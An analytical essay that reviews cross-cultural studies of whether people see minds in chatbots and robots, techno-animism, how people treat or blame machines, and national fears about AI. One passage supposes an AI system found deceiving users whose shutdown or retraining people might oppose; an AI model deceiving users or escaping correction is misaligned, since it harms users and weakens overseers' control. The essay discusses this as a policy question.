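Defenders of techno-animism could reply that the theory is about things with bodies, such as robot dogs, and not about text on a screen. This is reasonable, but they would then have to stop claiming that animism explains attitudes to chatbots, the kind of AI most people now encounter. They could also reply that a soul need not be humanlike, so a Japanese participant could have sensed a spirit in the chatbot while rating it as machine-like.

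### Having a mind without being like a human

Some evidence suggests that people in East Asia more easily treat having a mind and being humanlike as separate. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) distinguishes three tendencies that researchers often group together as anthropomorphism: humanization (placing a robot close to humans), mentalization (explaining its actions by thoughts and wishes) and spiritualism (believing that it has a spirit).

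Participants looked at 13 scenes of a humanoid robot called iCub doing everyday things. For each scene, they rated how well a mechanical description fitted (for instance, that iCub was scanning its surroundings) and how well a mental one did (for instance, that it was interested in the objects in front of it). They also moved a slider between the outlines of a robot and a human, and rated how far they thought iCub had a spirit or was conscious. A separate questionnaire measured animist beliefs, such as that a spirit lives in the sea.

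Spatola and colleagues then compared 153 Koreans and Japanese with 160 Germans and Americans. In the Western group, more animist people put the robot closer to humans. The model explained 13 per cent of the variation in humanization and 3.5 per cent of the variation in mentalization. In the East Asian group, it explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in humanization and 12 per cent in mentalization. Spatola and colleagues conclude that Westerners asked "Does this robot have a mind?" tend to consider how human it is, while East Asians tend to consider whether it can think and feel.

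If they are right, a scale from machine-like to humanlike may miss some of the mind that Japanese people see in a chatbot. Japan's low score would then be weaker evidence against techno-animism. But in the same data, the East Asians were hardly more animist than the Westerners, which is a bigger problem for the theory. The difference between the groups accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in animism. Even if animism strongly affected how people see robots, a difference that small could not produce a large gap between East and West.

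The study has other weaknesses. Only 54 participants were Japanese. The sample was young, 70 per cent female, and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Spatola and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the groups differ. Explaining the robot's behaviour in mental terms was so strongly correlated with saying it had a spirit (0.73) that the two tendencies may not be distinct.

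### What ten data points can show

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tried a broader cultural explanation. They measured each country's cultural distance from the United States with an index based on people's answers to questions about their values. The correlation between this distance and the average humanlikeness rating was 0.52.

With so few countries, a correlation of that size could easily be a coincidence. The usual test converts the correlation *r* and the number of countries *n* into a statistic *t*:

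*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.52 × √8 / √(1 − 0.27) ≈ 1.72

For ten countries, *t* has to reach 2.31 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Solving the formula for *r* gives the smallest correlation that would pass:

*r* = 2.31 / √(2.31² + 8) ≈ 0.63

The reported p-value was 0.127. If cultural distance had no connection with anthropomorphism, samples of ten countries would still produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one.

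Recruiting more people in the same ten countries would hardly help, because each country still counts as one data point. With 15 countries, a correlation of 0.52 would have been statistically significant. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 countries, enough for a correlation of 0.44 to be significant. Researchers would need about 27 countries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.52.

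Even a significant result would be weak evidence about animism. Japan and Egypt differ from the United States in different ways, and a single measure of distance doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why three-quarters rated the chatbot as conscious

In the ten-country survey, 75 per cent of participants rated GPT-4o as conscious or somewhat conscious. When asked in open questions what had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human, about 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22 per cent how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 per cent, or at most five of 1,100 people, mentioned consciousness.

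These results are compatible because a rating scale and an open question measure different things. The scale introduced the idea of consciousness, and participants had to take a position on it. Many had probably never considered whether a chatbot was conscious, and having just had a pleasant conversation with one, they leaned towards yes. Their answers to the open questions showed what they had noticed without prompting. Participants may also have taken "conscious" to mean alert or responsive, which describes a good chatbot fairly well but doesn't imply that it feels anything.

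Counting errors are a less likely explanation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the open answers into 38 categories. The two humans who checked a sample often disagreed (their average agreement was 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the true share of answers mentioning consciousness could be higher than 0.5 per cent. But even if the model missed nine out of ten mentions, the share would still be under 5 per cent.

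Other surveys, worded differently, have produced very different results. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, according to a summary by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds. In experiments reported in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 people imagined future AI systems that nobody could tell apart from humans and, on average, thought they would be about as conscious as an ant. Yet the University of Waterloo reports that when researchers asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could have the capacity for consciousness, most said yes, and heavier users were more likely to. Because answers vary so much with wording, it makes sense to compare countries only on the same question.

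### Arabic speakers and Southern Europeans

The Collective Intelligence Project asks people in about 70 countries the same questions in its online surveys, *Global Dialogues*. In one round, 36.3 per cent of 1,023 participants said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This question combines two experiences, so someone could say yes because a chatbot was sympathetic after a bad day, without suspecting that it was conscious. The Project's *How the World Lives with AI* presents the figure as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious, which is a much stronger claim.

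Participants also responded to the statement that they will always see AI as a well-oiled machine and do not believe in its consciousness. Between 93 and 100 per cent of participants from Arabic-speaking regions agreed, compared with 19 to 22 per cent of those from Southern Europe.

Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, found that cultural groups differed more in their scepticism about AI consciousness than in their belief in it (0.327 against 0.239 on the project's index of divergence). Believers usually described something an AI had done, such as gradually changing its tone. Sceptics tended to say that a bot could not be conscious, whatever it did. The project takes this to mean that scepticism is often a shared cultural norm, while belief comes from personal experience.

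Islamic teaching that only God can give a soul would fit this pattern, but Catholic teaching is much the same on this point, and Southern Europe is largely Catholic. So the doctrine alone can't explain why the two regions are at opposite ends, though it might still matter if Arabic-speaking participants were more devout.

The groups may also have been very small, since the Collective Intelligence Project surveys about 1,000 people per round, or roughly 14 per country. If all 14 members of an Arabic-speaking group agreed with the sceptical statement, the true share among the people they represent could be as low as 77 per cent. If 3 out of 15 Southern Europeans agreed, the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so there would probably be a real gap even with groups this small. But the gap is probably smaller than the survey found, because it was one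 of the sharpest divides in the project's results, and such extreme results usually shrink when researchers repeat a survey.

### How Egyptians can find a chatbot humanlike but not conscious

Egypt was one of the six countries where people found GPT-4o most humanlike, yet Arabic speakers almost unanimously rejected AI consciousness. Both results can be true, because someone can find a chatbot witty and attentive in conversation and still be sure that it has no inner life. The six-country experiment gives some support to this distinction, since participants rated the more humanlike chatbot higher for humanlikeness but not for consciousness.

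This explanation is weaker if most of the Egyptian participants also rated the chatbot as conscious, and many probably did. If none had, about 83 per cent of the participants in the other nine countries would have had to do so for the overall figure to reach 75 per cent.

Both results could then come from *acquiescence*, the tendency of some people to accept whatever a survey proposes. It could raise ratings for "humanlike" and "conscious" in one survey and agreement with a denial of consciousness in the other. Researchers could test this by showing half of an Arabic-speaking sample the sceptical statement and the other half its opposite. If large majorities of both halves agreed with the statement they saw, neither survey's result would be good evidence of what people believe.

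### Machines now and machines in the future

*Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, a June 2026 talk at the European Association of Social Psychology's meeting on *Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior*, compared 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Countries differed more in how conscious people thought AI already was than in how conscious they expected it to become. Perceived experience better predicted whether people thought AI was conscious now, while perceived agency better predicted whether they thought it would be conscious later.

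People in different countries gave more similar answers when asked about the future, which fits better with the idea that they mainly disagree about how impressive today's products are. If religious traditions determined what people think machines could ever be, national differences should persist in those answers, because someone who believes that only God can give a soul has no reason to expect engineers to do so in 20 years. However, the study included no East Asian country, so it could not test the contrast between Japan and the West. People may also have given similar answers about the future because nobody knows much about it.

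### Do only Westerners think human minds are special?

Yam and colleagues' argument relies on Westerners being more inclined than others to believe that humans are unique. Research on how people view animals suggests that at least part of this belief exists almost everywhere. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities, in countries including Japan, China, India, Indonesia, Zambia, Peru, Syria and Germany, for *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*. Interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings and, if so, whether these are like human ones.

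Most people thought that animals have both thoughts and feelings. According to the researchers' statistical model, a child of average age (almost 11) had an 88 per cent chance of saying that animals have thoughts and a 97 per cent chance of saying that they have feelings. But in 31 of the 33 communities, children were most likely to say that animals' thoughts are different from human ones. The exceptions were rural communities in the Republic of the Congo and Colombia. Adults had an estimated 80 per cent chance of answering "different" in urban communities and 57 per cent in rural ones.

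People disagreed more about feelings. In 11 communities, adults were more likely to say that animals' feelings are like human feelings than that they are different, and in 10 the reverse was true.

These answers don't show that everyone is anthropocentric, because people can consider machine thought different from human thought without considering it worse. But the answers weaken Yam and colleagues' suggestion that Westerners fear robots partly because they consider human intelligence unique. If people in Japan and Indonesia also consider human thought unique, they should find a clever chatbot unsettling for the same reason.

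Beliefs about animals may not carry over to machines. The adult samples were also small, averaging fewer than six people per community, and the Max Planck Society's *How people see animals* (2025) says there were too few participants to generalise to all people.

People seem much more willing to accept that animals have minds than that machines do. The Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses AI to study animal communication, helped run another round of Global Dialogues, with 1,057 participants from 67 countries (Earth Species Project, *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication*, 2025). The Collective Intelligence Project reports that more than 90 per cent of them at least somewhat believed that animals have their own languages, cultures and emotions.

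Some links between mind and morality also look similar across cultures. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* covered 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, moral standing was most closely related to the perceived capacity for pleasure and pain.

### Translation

Comparisons like these depend on people in different countries understanding the question in the same way, which is difficult with words for mental states. In Spanish and Portuguese, for example, *consciente* often just means "aware of something", so a Mexican who calls a chatbot *consciente* may be claiming less than an American who calls it "conscious".

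People in different countries may also divide up the mind differently. Neldner and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Weisman and others in five countries. In China, Thailand and the United States, people's judgments formed the same three clusters, body, heart and mind, that Weisman had earlier found among Americans. In Ghana and Vanuatu, there was no separate "heart" cluster, and social emotions were spread between body and mind. People in Ghana might therefore take a question about a chatbot's empathy to be partly about thinking, while people in the United States might take it to be mainly about emotion.

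The usual measure of agency may have a Western slant too. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) criticises it for focusing on self-control, which suits cultures where people see themselves as independent. The researchers added items about harmony and flexibility for cultures where people define themselves more by their relationships. If someone in China thinks of a capable AI as one that adapts to others, a scale about self-control won't measure all the agency they see in it.

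Some communities also discourage guessing at what others think. Neldner and colleagues found that adolescents in a community of the Hai||om, a people in Namibia who live partly by foraging, were more likely to deny than to affirm that animals have thoughts, although adults mostly affirmed it. The researchers suggest that the adolescents may have been learning a local norm that nobody can know another's mind. Survey researchers could easily mistake this reluctance to guess for disbelief.

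### Answering styles

People use rating scales differently even when they understand them the same way. Survey researchers have often found that Japanese and Korean respondents prefer the middle of a scale, while Latin Americans choose the ends more often. This could explain part of the gap in humanlikeness ratings, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Americans and Germans were also in the lower group. For answering style to produce the whole 0.69-point gap, about a third of the people in the higher group would have had to answer two points above their real opinion.

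Researchers could reduce the problem by asking each person to rate several things, such as a chatbot, a calculator and a dog. Someone who tends to give high ratings will do so for all three, so the difference between their ratings of the chatbot and the calculator should be a better measure of how much mind they see in the chatbot than the chatbot rating alone.

### Online samples and missing countries

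Most of this research is done online, so its samples represent some countries better than others. Nearly everyone in Germany uses the internet, but in Nigeria and India people who take online surveys tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. An online survey that compares Germans with Nigerians is therefore partly comparing a whole population with a privileged minority.

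Age probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of countries. In the ten-country survey, humanlikeness ratings rose with age until the late forties and then declined. If the samples from poorer countries were younger, that should have lowered their scores rather than raised them.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also excluded about 30 per cent of the people who took the ten-country survey, mostly for failing an attention check, and about a third of those in the six-country experiment. Attention checks catch careless respondents, but they can also remove people who are unused to surveys, who may be more common in some countries than in others.

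GPT-4o received its instructions in English but talked with participants in nine languages, and it may have sounded more natural in some than in others. Participants also chose what to discuss. A higher rating in Jakarta than in Berlin could therefore partly reflect a livelier conversation.

The sample has no Chinese participants. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had planned to include some, but people in China could not use the model. Any comparison between China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, therefore has to rely on other surveys.

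## Whether seeing a mind in a machine changes how people treat it

People can tell a survey that a chatbot is conscious without acting on that belief. The belief matters to AI safety only if it changes how they behave, for instance by leading them to treat machines more kindly, trust them more or fear them more.

### Cheating a machine for money

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) tested how people treat machines when kindness costs them money. They had 600 people in Japan play one of two economic games online against either a human or an AI, and compared their choices with those of 604 Americans from an earlier study.

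In the Trust game, the opener can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the responder decide. The responder can then give each player 70 points, or betray the opener's trust by taking 100 and leaving the opener with nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. But each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Against a defector, for example, defecting earns 30 points and cooperating earns none.

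Each person played once, for real money. Those paired with an AI read that its developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, and nobody received the money it won.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, openers | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
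| Trust game, responders | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

In both countries, players who moved first trusted the AI at least as much as they trusted people. Among players who moved second, Americans shared the points with an AI less than half as often as with a human. Japanese players also shared less often with an AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

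Afterwards, players rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited an AI averaged 0.7, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a human. Japanese players who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human. Yet only 70 per cent of Japanese responders had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 83 per cent of Americans.

Karpus and colleagues describe the exploitation of cooperative machines as absent in Japan, but their data cannot support so strong a claim. If Japanese people exploit machines slightly more than they exploit humans, by the amount these results suggest, a study of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. It is safer to say that they exploit machines less than Americans do, but even this depends on the Trust game, because the difference between the countries was not significant in the Prisoner's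 Dilemma alone.

The Trust game may be the better test. People can defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they are afraid of being cheated, but a responder in the Trust game already knows that the AI has cooperated, so taking the 100 points can only be greed.

A longer game showed no difference between the countries. De Melo, Terada and Santos (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had 945 people in Japan and the United States play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner with a virtual face. They told players the partner was either a person or a machine, though it was always a computer script. When the face looked foreign, players cooperated in about 41 per cent of rounds with supposed humans and 34 per cent with supposed machines. The Japanese showed this bias as much as the Americans did.

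The bias disappeared when the face looked like someone from the player's own country, or when a foreign face showed joy after both sides cooperated and regret after exploiting the player. These faces thus had the same effect on players in both countries that techno-animism is supposed to have on the Japanese.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the Trust game result. Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean country of residence, as they acknowledge, so any difference between Japan and the United States could explain the result. They collected the Japanese data between June and August 2021, after the American study. Both datasets are older than ChatGPT, and "an AI" probably means something different to most people now.

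More importantly, they did not ask players whether they thought the AI had a mind. They suggest that Japanese players may have felt guilty because those players think machines can be hurt, but also that the players may have worried about their own reputation or imagined a human who would benefit from the AI's winnings. More religious players did not treat the AI differently from less religious ones, which does not fit well with an explanation based on Shinto.

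Karpus and colleagues expect driverless taxis to succeed in Tokyo before New York, because they think American drivers and pedestrians will take advantage of cars that yield to them. But such taxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco when the paper appeared, so people's willingness to exploit a machine evidently doesn't stop a country from deploying it.

### Shooting at robots

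*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) measured people's beliefs directly. It asked 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States to judge 13 scenes in which someone mistreats a robot, for example by firing a pellet gun at it or making fun of its drawing. The Japanese participants disapproved more, by about half a standard deviation. At that difference, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would disapprove more than a randomly chosen US participant about 65 per cent of the time.

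The survey also measured animism (for example, the belief that a handmade object acquires part of its maker's soul) and anthropocentrism (for example, the belief that humans are the most important species). In Japan, people one standard deviation more animist than average scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care for robots. In the United States, people one standard deviation more anthropocentric than average scored 0.22 standard deviations lower.

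This comparison within Japan is better evidence than a comparison of national averages, because two Japanese people who differ in animism usually still share a language, a government and an economy. The sample was also large, at almost 2,000 participants. The animists among them were kinder to robots than the others were, as techno-animism predicts. If they had been no kinder, that would have been strong evidence against it.

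However, the techno-animist theory failed another test. Average animism was practically the same in both countries, so greater animism cannot explain why the Japanese cared more about robots. Defenders of the theory could reply that Ikari and colleagues left out questions about divinity in nature because the researchers considered them too specific to Shinto. But the remaining questions are closer to what techno-animists usually talk about, which is souls in manufactured things.

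Ikari and colleagues call anthropocentrism the main driver of the difference between the countries. Their own figures suggest that its contribution was small. Americans were 0.34 standard deviations more anthropocentric than the Japanese. Multiplying this by the American slope gives the amount by which it should have lowered their care for robots:

0.34 × 0.22 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is about a seventh of the gap. Greater empathy in Japan cannot explain the rest, because the Americans scored higher on concern for other people. Familiarity cannot explain it either, because the two samples reported similar exposure to robots, and in both countries people with more exposure cared slightly less about robots.

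Perhaps the Japanese participants were stricter about bad behaviour in general. Ikari and colleagues did not ask about the same acts against humans, so they could not test this. People can also condemn someone who shoots at a robot because he is damaging another person's property, or because they dislike what the act reveals about him, without thinking the robot feels anything.

In the United States, people with stronger animist beliefs cared slightly less about robots. Ikari and colleagues suggest that a humanlike machine is unsettling in a culture that sharply separates humans from everything else. Yet *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* found that techno-animism was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AI. Animism and techno-animism may have little in common. Someone can feel that a grandfather's watch holds a trace of him and still find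 the idea of a soul in a robot absurd or horrible.

### Making friends with a chatbot

Researchers in Canada ran two studies, with 1,659 participants in total, on how people feel about becoming close to a chatbot. In one, 675 students at a Canadian university said how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Both groups preferred the friend, but the chatbot's ratings were much closer to the humans' among students of East Asian descent than among students of European descent.

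This comparison is useful because the students attended the same university. Among students of East Asian descent, those born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot less than those born elsewhere. If growing up in Canada is the reason, a culture's attitude to machines can fade within a generation.

The other study compared 360 Americans, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Japanese participants also expected to enjoy the chatbot more, relative to human company, than Americans did.

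Participants then read a conversation between a person and either another human or a chatbot, after which the person reported feeling emotionally connected to their partner. Chinese participants approved of the two friendships about equally. Japanese participants approved less of the friendship with the chatbot than of the one with the human, and this gap was not significantly different from the American one. They were also more unnerved than the Americans by both friendships. Techno-animism would lead us to expect the Japanese to be the most relaxed of the three groups.

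The Canadian researchers attribute much of the cultural difference to anthropomorphism, based on a *mediation analysis*. Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third, as when rain causes car accidents by making the road slippery. They argue that an East Asian background makes people anthropomorphise technology more, which makes them more comfortable with chatbots.

To test this, researchers check whether the groups differ in anthropomorphism, and whether people who anthropomorphise more also like chatbots more. They then compare people from different groups who anthropomorphise equally. If the gap in how much the groups like chatbots shrinks, anthropomorphism may explain the part that disappeared. The gap shrank in the three-country study, even when the analysis included how much advanced technology people had in their daily lives.

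The effect was much weaker among the students. The general measure of anthropomorphism did not significantly explain the gap, so the researchers tried one question from that measure, on whether the average robot is conscious. Belief in robot consciousness accounted for 0.06 points of the gap, or roughly a ninth, and the other 0.49 points remained. The two groups of students did not differ significantly in animism.

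Even a strong mediation result would not prove that seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people comfortable with it, because these participants answered all the questions in a single survey. People may come to see chatbots as humanlike because they enjoy using them, or a general enthusiasm for technology could raise both. The mediation analysis would give much the same result in all three cases.

Participants were also predicting how they would feel, because none of them talked to a chatbot for the study. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, Japanese participants did talk to one, and they sometimes trusted it less when it was more humanlike.

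### Blame and protection

People also have to decide whom to blame when a machine does harm. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, told students in Japan and online workers in the United States about a runaway train about to kill four miners. A repairman, or in another version a repair robot, could save them by opening a chute, but a fifth miner would fall through it and die.

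People blamed the repairman and the robot about equally for opening the chute. They blamed the robot more for doing nothing, with an average score of 23.7 compared with 14.3 for the repairman. This pattern did not differ significantly between Japan and the United States. An earlier experiment with a similar story had found the same pattern among 503 Japanese adults.

The Americans and the Japanese differed in other answers. About 25 per cent of Americans said that a robot was not a proper target of moral judgment, often because they thought its programmers were responsible, compared with 19 per cent of the Japanese. The Japanese also thought robots more capable of feeling (3.45 against 2.17 on a ten-point scale) and rated their agency higher (7.28 against 5.96).

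Komatsu and colleagues found that perceiving more mind in robots, whether as experience or agency, did not explain why the Japanese were readier than the Americans to judge them. The samples were not well matched in age, as the Japanese students were 21 on average and the Americans 37.

A public that holds a robot responsible for a death may put less pressure on the company that built it, which could be bad for AI safety.

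People in different cultures also seem to reason alike about what to protect. Most of the early evidence came from Western participants, but *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* found that in all six countries it covered, moral standing was tied more closely to a perceived capacity to feel than to perceived agency.

If this also applies to AI, countries could differ in how much feeling they see in a machine but agree on how to treat a machine that feels. For example, a Brazilian and an Indian who both thought a robot could suffer would both want to protect it. But the six countries do not include Japan, China or the United States, so the study can't settle the usual argument about East and West.

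People may also give machines some moral consideration without seeing much of a mind in them. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people thought a robot dog called Jennie was more capable of feeling than any other AI in the study, but still rated it far below an ant. Yet they rated AI systems higher on moral questions than on questions about their minds. Politeness, habit or sympathy for doglike machines could contribute to this difference.

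### Feeling machines and independent machines

To find out whether seeing a mind in a machine causes people to treat it differently, researchers have to vary how much of a mind people see in it. Pauketat and colleagues did this with Corion, the imaginary assistant in their four experiments. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze entered the room, then stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Every participant also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime.

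Describing Corion as sentient or autonomous made people more concerned for AI. In all three experiments that varied sentience, people who read about a sentient Corion agreed more strongly that considerations of fairness apply to AI. In two of the three, they also agreed more strongly that AI deserves respect and that people should not damage it without its consent. Autonomy had similar effects, but sentience had larger ones when an experiment varied both.

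The sense of threat, by contrast, rose consistently with autonomy, but it rose with sentience in only one experiment. Participants in that experiment were not told how autonomous Corion was, and they seem to have inferred it from sentience. Learning that Corion could feel raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points out of 100. In the later experiments, which described both capacities, sentience no longer increased the sense of threat. People who seem to fear a sentient machine may therefore fear the autonomy they assume it has.

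Another possible reason, according to Pauketat and colleagues, is that they ran the later experiments after ChatGPT's release, when news about AI had changed. The effects on perceived threat were also small. In the experiment that varied only autonomy, it raised agreement that AI is harmful by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Individual animist beliefs do not seem to explain these reactions. Pauketat and colleagues measured techno-animism in the first two experiments, and the results were similar when they took it into account. All the participants were American, though, so the experiments cannot show whether people in Japan or China would react the same way.

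The results need not conflict with Gray and Wegner's finding that a computer capable of hunger and fear made people uneasy, because people can be uneasy about something without thinking it dangerous. A doll that appears to be in pain, for example, is disturbing even though people don't expect it to harm them.

### More caution or less?

Seeing experience in a machine mostly makes people more careful about how they treat it. Seeing agency in it also makes them more wary of what it might do, at least in the United States. We therefore can't tell just from knowing that a country "sees minds in machines" whether to expect its people to want stricter rules.

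Concern for a machine could push safety policy in opposite directions. If a company discovers that its AI system is deceiving users, a person who thinks the system can suffer may object to shutting it down or retraining it, and that objection would make the system harder to control. The same person may also support a ban, because they think companies should never have built a machine that can suffer. Such mixed reactions could help explain why the effect of Corion's sentience on support for bans changed direction between experiments.

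By the standard set out at the beginning, an effect that changes direction counts against the link between mind perception and fear or trust. The link looks stronger if we divide it in two, with seeing experience in a machine leading to moral concern and seeing agency leading to a sense of threat. But this division counts against techno-animism, which doesn't explain the fear. It treats a soul as a reason for comfort, whether the machine is a toy dog or a system that can act on its own.

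The link between seeing agency in a machine and fearing it, which matters most for loss of control, may also depend on culture. Japanese students in Komatsu and colleagues' study attributed more agency to robots than the Americans did, yet they considered the robot in the story more trustworthy (6.52 against 5.95 on a ten-point scale). Researchers could easily test whether an independent machine frightens people in Japan too by giving them the descriptions of Corion.

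## Which countries fear AI, and what predicts the fear

The Japanese feel about AI almost exactly as Germans do, though they should be unusually enthusiastic if seeing souls in machines made people comfortable with them. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

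| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 47% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 74% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
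| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |

### Asia is less enthusiastic than its reputation

South Koreans and Indians were the least likely of the 25 publics to be mainly concerned. Few of them were mainly excited either, and about a quarter of Indians gave none of the three answers. Indonesians were close to the median for both concern (34 per cent) and excitement (16 per cent). The Japanese were a little less concerned than the median and no more excited.

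The gap in concern about AI between older and younger Japanese adults is larger than the gap between Japan and Germany. Among Japanese adults aged 50 and over, 38 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 14 per cent of those under 35. Older people were also more worried in most of the other countries, so the age gap probably has little to do with Japan. But it counts against attributing Japanese ease with machines to an old tradition, because it is the young who are at ease.

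Ipsos, a polling company, finds more enthusiasm in Asia than Pew does. It asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, products and services using AI excited an average of 51 per cent of respondents and made 50 per cent nervous. People in Asia and Latin America were generally more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Britain was near the anxious end, with 29 per cent excited and 62 per cent nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

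Ipsos mostly surveys online, while Pew interviewed Indians and Indonesians face to face, so it also reached people who seldom use the internet. Ipsos also asks about "products and services," which may remind people of a translation app, whereas Pew asks about "daily life," which could include their job or their children's school.

Some reports of Asian optimism about AI rely on questions that don't measure optimism. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) calls Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic, and notes that over 80 per cent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People who expect to lose their jobs could also agree with that prediction.

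Pew did not survey China, where other pollsters find some of the world's most favourable opinions of AI. *China's Last Bus*, an article in Asterisk, cites Stanford figures in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. China therefore fits the idea of an optimistic Asia much better than Japan does, although writers who attribute that optimism to animism take most of their examples from Japan.

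The Japanese are also selective about what they want AI to do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children or provide personal care. This fits the Confucian idea that a machine may suit some roles and not others better than it fits a general fondness for machines with souls.

### Jobs, elections, control and extinction

India seems to be one of the least worried countries in Pew's survey but one of the most worried in others. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, call the dangers of AI "very serious" in both India and the United States, the highest share in the survey. Indonesia followed at 39 per cent, while young people in China were far less concerned.

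An Ipsos survey of predictions for 2023 had a similar result. On average, 27 per cent of people in 34 countries thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world that year. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), the share was significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China, which are usually enthusiastic about AI.

People can expect great benefits from a technology and still think it dangerous. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could also raise scores for both hope and fear. Pew's question is less prone to this problem because respondents choose among three answers rather than agree or disagree with a statement.

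The fear most relevant to AI safety is that humans will lose control. The survey behind *Beyond Killer Robots* measured this fear and three others. Ipsos ran it in early 2026 with 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, who rated their agreement with a statement about each fear from 1 to 7. The table gives national averages, ordered by concern about control.

| Country | We risk losing control over our lives | Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | AI will probably cause mass unemployment | AI will help parties manipulate voters |
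|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.34 | 5.60 | 5.36 | 5.28 |
| France | 5.31 | 5.65 | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| United States | 5.27 | 5.59 | 5.23 | 5.16 |
| Spain | 5.19 | 5.40 | 5.34 | 5.24 |
| Italy | 5.12 | 4.85 | 5.10 | 4.91 |
| Taiwan | 5.11 | 5.33 | 5.29 | 4.81 |
| Germany | 5.05 | 5.03 | 4.49 | 5.11 |
| Finland | 4.74 | 5.54 | 4.94 | 5.08 |
| China | 4.20 | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.55 |

Countries that worried less about one of the four fears did not always worry less about the others. Finns worried less than most about losing control of their lives but almost as much as Americans about a threat to humanity. The Chinese were the least worried about control by a wide margin, yet about as worried as Italians about humanity's survival. Even on control, the Chinese average was slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

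Taiwan and China share a language and a Buddhist, Daoist and Confucian heritage, but the Taiwanese were almost a full point more worried about losing control than the mainland Chinese, and about as worried as Germans and Italians. If we picked one person at random from each population, the Taiwanese person would be the more worried of the two about two times in three. The Communist Party suppressed religion on the mainland for decades, so the old traditions may be stronger in Taiwan. If so, techno-animism would predict that the Taiwanese are more relaxed about AI than the mainland Chinese, but they are more worried.

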